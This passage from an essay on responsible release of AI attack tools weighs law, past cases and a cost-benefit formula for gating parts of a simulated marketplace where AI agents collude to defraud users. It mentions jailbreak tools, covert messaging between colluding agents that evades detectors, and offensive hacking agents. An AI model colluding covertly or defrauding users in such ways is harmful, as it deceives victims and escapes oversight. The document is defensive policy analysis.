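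The answer about internal testing doesn't apply to a published simulator, but other parts of the Act support the same conclusion. The Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under a few specific rules. A university team that posts an attack simulator would therefore probably have no duties under the Act, although a company that sold one might.

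Even the duty that Riegler and colleagues propose would not restrict publication. It would require people who report or rely on a system's capabilities to measure them properly, and Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore it. The duty would help with release decisions indirectly, because a team that had to measure what its harness adds to a model would have part of the evidence about uplift that the three papers lack.

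Enforcement currently focuses on models. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test those models and restrict their availability. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for high-risk systems, which might apply to some harnesses, will start in December 2027 at the earliest. If a published harness makes an open model much better at fraud, the AI Office can investigate the model's developer, even though the developer may not know about the harness and cannot recall the weights.

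## Comparing the cases and working through a release decision

Conference rules and export law leave most of the release decision to the researchers. The table compares earlier cases on five features relevant to that decision.

| Case | Works on real targets? | Attackers' substitutes | Could anyone apply a fix? | Could the owner undo the release? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAgent4Collusion and MAFF-Bench | After adaptation | General agent tools, cheap labour | Platforms and banks, in part | No | No known misuse |
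| Swarm-attack | The jailbreaking half does | Published jailbreak tools | Model developers | No | No known misuse |
| Computer worm | Yes | Possibly criminals' private work | Network owners, one flaw at a time | Code not released | No known recipient of the code |
| Swarm traces | In part | The original links, still online | Hugging Face, which had changed its keys | No | Security researchers studied the scripts |
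| ARTEX | Yes | Other open frameworks | Network owners, slowly | No | Criminal use within about a month |
| Mimikatz | Yes | Few at first | Microsoft | No | Stronger Windows security, wide criminal use |
| Cobalt Strike | Yes | Metasploit and others | No single flaw to fix | In part, through the courts | Criminals spread stolen copies |
| Bird flu papers | With a laboratory and skill | Few | Health agencies, slowly | No | No known attack |
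| Toxin-screening study | With a laboratory and skill | Open design tools | Screening companies | Only for future applicants | Companies updated their software first |
| GPT-2 | Yes | A similar model after six months | Platforms, in part | No, but OpenAI could stop between steps | No known major misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | A rival model within weeks | Software makers | Yes, by ending access | Many flaws found, fewer fixed |

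Criminals adopted ARTEX and Mimikatz, which worked on real computers without modification. Nobody has detected misuse of the fraud simulators, which need adapting first. Fixes helped most when a few organisations could apply them on everyone's behalf, as the DNA-screening companies did. These are only a few cases, and several are famous because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how much each feature contributed to the outcome.

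Only material that stayed on its owner's servers could be withdrawn completely. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people still distributing ARTEX after its developer had taken it down. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) also reports that a paid edition was in use and that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it.

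### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why the same publication can protect people in one field and endanger them in another. Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use it and don't already have the knowledge. The biggest gains therefore go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the work but couldn't have produced it. Who falls in this zone depends on which part of a release is considered. A new insight helps experts most, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

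Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers together, because secrecy affects the most capable ones least. Their advice is a useful check on arguments about the strongest attackers, such as the one Riegler and colleagues made for releasing swarm-attack.

Publication helps defenders if they would not have found the problem themselves, if it leads more people to work on the problem, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread. Spreading the solution is often the hard part. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Websites are much easier to fix, since a change to the code protects every visitor at once.

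Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with misuse risks will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on reasoning about the two fields and did not count outcomes. They also left out the wider benefits of open science, which could justify a publication that does some harm to security.

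Their most disputable advice is that researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten teams could each publish because they expect the other nine to, even if all ten would prefer that nobody did. The advice makes sense among researchers who follow the same norms, but it works less well when the other publisher is an anonymous developer who doesn't. A reasonable compromise is to consider only the substitutes that already exist, and to review the decision in a few months if more are expected.

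More recent guidance uses similar criteria. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends basing release decisions on how severe a weakness is, how well the attack transfers and scales, and whether anyone can patch it. It treats attacks that transfer, scale or work on open-weight models as the most concerning.

### How long a head start should last

Neither framework specifies how long defenders should have the material before everyone else. Two mathematical models from 2026 address this question for AI models, and part of the reasoning behind them also applies to simulators.

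*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats release as a game in which an AI company chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Defenders and attackers then race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships.

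In any week, each step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model in use. A step with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average time each side needs for one flaw. The attacker's times below are for finding the flaw independently.

| AI model in use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
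| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides have the same model, the attacker finishes first, and upgrading both to Mythos Preview doubles the attacker's lead. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender finishes in 10.2 weeks and the attacker in 11.7. When Landolt and colleagues solved the full game with two flaws, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. When they varied the estimated probabilities, giving defenders some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs.

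The direction of this result is more believable than the figure of 168 days. GPT-5.1 produced the weekly probabilities by playing five imaginary security experts. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start fell to 12 weeks. Nobody knows what a week's delay costs, so the team chose a figure from the range in which an intermediate head start comes out best. That choice partly determines the result, although a head start also came out best at the other costs they examined. The model also assumes that attackers stay a full generation behind until the head start ends, with no leaks or rival models, but GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks.

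Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes substitutes. In Commey's model, skilled attackers and defenders who are refused access each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. The capability that a release can be expected to add for a group after t years is

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the released model is to that group. In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, a release adds 39% of its full usefulness to the skilled attackers after one year and 50% to the defenders. Restricting the model would therefore hold back defenders more than the attackers whom people worry about most. However, an opportunistic attacker with no other source gains the full 100%, so restriction may still be right.

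Commey also calculates the chance that a head start works, meaning that defenders have protection running before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the skilled attackers' rate. Defenders who need two years on average, facing attackers who need three months, have an 11% chance of benefiting from a one-year head start. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders need about five months, and the formula gives 70%. Making the head start longer hardly helps the slow defenders. Even if it never ended, their chance would stay at 11%.

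The constant rates can't represent a leak that gives everyone the model on the same day. Commey also counts each substitute as either adequate or useless, though a general agent framework might do half of what a specialised one does. The rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Both models assume that defenders can turn access into protection. A simulator's developers can plan for this by tying each stage of a release to completed work instead of a date. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find flaws in mobile apps, does this for software. Its developers found 23 new flaws while building and running it. They release the test material for a flaw only once the flaw is public, and will add more material as fixes ship. A fraud team could similarly release the next part of its simulator after a marketplace has tested a new rule against the swarm.

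### Hacking agents built for defence

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) call for defenders to build strong attacking agents to learn which flaws criminals are likely to exploit. They argue that AI lets criminals try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attack that usually fails can still be profitable. Criminals who run open-weight models can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse.

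The proposal combines staged release with containment. Developers would test each version of an agent and use its score to decide where it may run. The strongest agents would stay in audited test ranges that record every action. Developers would use these agents' successful attacks to help train separate agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws, and would release those separate agents to the public.

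Earlier in the same paper, Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls on AI models fail, noting that restricted models can leak and that other people can rebuild them. The same could happen to their hacking agents, which weakens this plan. After a leak, defenders would still have the patches they had already installed. But the plan also creates a trained attacker that someone could steal, so it depends heavily on Zhuo and colleagues being right that criminals will build such agents anyway. The proposal does not specify the scores for each tier or who would do the auditing.

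Attack and defence tools also overlap in hacking, because an agent that finds flaws in its user's code can find them in someone else's. They overlap less in fraud, because a detector trained on a swarm's behaviour can flag colluding accounts but cannot befriend a victim or ask for money.

### A fraud simulator, part by part

Suppose a team has built a simulated marketplace in which AI agents pose as sellers, reviewers and happy customers to cheat other users. For each part of the simulator, the team estimates four quantities:

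- D is the harm that defenders would avoid if the part were public.
- d is the share of D that gated access would deliver anyway.
- A is the harm that attackers would add using the part if it were public.
- a is the share of A that would happen anyway, through substitutes or leaks.

Gated access already gives defenders d × D, so opening the part to everyone adds only D(1 − d). By the same reasoning, it adds only A(1 − a) to the harm. Open release is therefore better than gating when

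D(1 − d) > A(1 − a).

All the numbers that follow are invented. One unit could stand for $1 million in losses over two years.

If the strategies that the swarm learned over thousands of runs have D = 10, d = 0.8, A = 4 and a = 0.3, opening them to everyone prevents 2 units of harm and adds 2.8, so the team should gate them. If criminals already know more of these strategies, so that a is 0.6, the added harm falls to 1.6 and the team should publish.

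Happe and colleagues suggest withholding a hacking tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence. Applied to the totals, this test would favour publishing the strategies in both cases, because the total for defence (10) is much larger than the total for misuse (4). The test doesn't account for how much of the defensive benefit is available without open release, which here is most of it.

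The next table applies the formula to the whole simulator. For each part, the last column gives the input that decides the choice and the value at which the choice would change if the other inputs stayed fixed.

| Part | D | d | A | a | Harm prevented by opening | Harm added by opening | Choice | Changes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | Open | A is above 15 |
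| Simulated victims | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Open | a is below 0.7 |
| Attacker prompts | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Open | a is below 0.8 |
| Coordination code | 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Gate | a is above 0.67 |
| Learned strategies | 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Gate | a is above 0.5 |
| Detector | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Open | d is above 0.6 |
| Raw logs | 6 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Gate | d is below 0.75 |

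**Environment.** A fake marketplace gives a fraudster almost nothing, so A determines the release decision. Teams can keep A low through design. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which simulates agents that jointly scout a web service while each looks harmless on its own, is fully public. Its environment rejects outside targets and contains no working exploits.

**Simulated victims.** Fraudsters can already rehearse their messages by asking a chatbot to play a customer, so *a* is high and the simulated victims are safe to publish. If the team had tuned them on records of real victims, *a* would be lower and the decision could change.

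**Attacker prompts.** Plain role instructions are also easy to replace. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate AI search results, withholds its content templates, although it reports that manipulators can already buy similar help. Withholding the templates probably prevents little harm, but it also has little downside if others can check the measurements without them. Prompts produced by a long automated search are harder to replace, so the team should treat them as learned strategies.

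**Coordination code and learned strategies** are the hardest cases to decide. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), which tries to detect hidden messages between colluding agents, recommends a split release. Everyone would get its detector, environments and benchmark, but only vetted researchers who sign an agreement would get the strongest hidden codes and the program that searched for them.

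**Detector.** Thousands of small shops would never apply for access, so d is low and openness adds a lot, but the risk is still substantial. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the makers of Grover ran its fake articles through their own detector and found that the ones that got past it were harder to catch until they retrained it on many of them. Fraudsters could select their messages in the same way, so the team should also publish the training code and let each shop build its own version. If most shops could use a detector hosted on the team's servers, d might rise above 0.6, and gating would be the better choice.

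**Raw logs.** Few people need every message the swarm wrote, and those who do can probably get through a vetting process. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of luring AI attackers into a decoy system, likewise withholds their full transcripts and command logs because these contain working exploits, with plans to publish the result of each run. The SwarmReconGuard records are safer to share because nothing in them works as an attack. A fraud team could make its logs safer too by removing the persuasive messages and keeping the times, account links and outcomes. If this cut A to 0.5 without much loss to defenders, open release would be the better choice by a wide margin.

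Parts can also raise each other's A when they are public together. Attacker prompts do little harm alone, but with public coordination code they form most of a working swarm. After deciding on each part, the team should apply the formula again to everything it plans to publish together. In this example the environment, victims, prompts and detector would be public, so the team would need to check how quickly an outsider could write the missing coordination code and use the detector to train the swarm.

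### Waiting when substitutes are uncertain

The formula doesn't account for the team being able to open a gated file later but not recall a public one. This matters when the team doesn't know the value of *a* but can find it out.

Return to the learned strategies, and suppose the team thinks there is an 80% chance that a is 0.6 and a 20% chance that it is 0.3. Compared with gating, publishing is 0.4 units better in the first case and 0.8 worse in the second. The average is

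0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16,

which seems to favour publishing at once. But the team could instead gate the strategies for three months, show them to fraud investigators at several banks, and ask how many they have already seen criminals use. If the answer points to 0.6, the team publishes and has lost three of the 24 months' benefit. If it points to 0.3, the strategies stay gated. Assuming the investigators' answers settle the question, waiting is worth

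0.8 × 0.4 × 21/24 = 0.28.

Waiting is better here because it avoids the one outcome the team couldn't reverse, even though publishing would probably turn out to be right. Waiting loses its advantage if the investigation takes a year or more. It also depends on gated access working from the first day, since defenders lose much more if they get nothing in the meantime.

The team could test the coordination code more directly by giving its paper to a programmer who has a coding agent but no access to the code, then measuring how long it takes to build a swarm that performs as well. If it takes a weekend, a is high and the gate protects very little.

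The team can publish the simulated marketplace while it investigates the rest. Even if attackers had no substitute for it, publishing it would add 1 unit of harm and prevent 3, so finding out whether they have one couldn't change the decision.

Gating also needs conditions for ending it. Commey wants every release decision to list the events that would reopen it, such as a new open-weight model, a large fall in running costs, or defenders' failure to deploy promised protections. A fraud team could add the release of a public tool that does the same job, or a leak of its own code. Either event would raise a, perhaps enough to make the gate pointless.

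### The objection that the numbers are invented

The best objection to such calculations is that people can choose the inputs to get the answer they want. A team that hopes to publish its strategies can set a at 0.6, while a critic can set it at 0.3. More elaborate mathematics doesn't remove the problem. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs, then repeated the comparison using the same equations but narrower and wider ranges for each input. Keeping a model under controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of the combinations from the narrow ranges and 32.3% from the wide ones.

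A team makes these guesses whether or not it writes them down. When a paper asserts that the benefits of release outweigh the risks, readers can't tell whether the authors think attackers would do little harm or already have something as good. If the team gives four numbers for each part, a critic can say which one is wrong and whether correcting it would change the decision. Some decisions also stay the same even if an estimate is far off. The simulated marketplace stays open unless A is 15 times the estimate, so arguing over whether A should be 1 or 2 is a waste of time.

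In close cases, the team can use the sum to decide what to measure. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured for AI models, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute and how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release. The time needed to find a substitute should be easier to estimate for a simulator, because testing how long it takes to rebuild one might take only days.

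This reply is less convincing for rare disasters. A 1% chance that the coordination code leads to a loss of 1,000 units adds 10 to A, more than the 6 in the table, and no test would show whether the probability is 1% or 0.01%. D is uncertain too, since public code might help somebody stop such an attack. A team that thinks a disaster is possible should explain separately how it could happen and who could stop it, instead of averaging it in with other outcomes.
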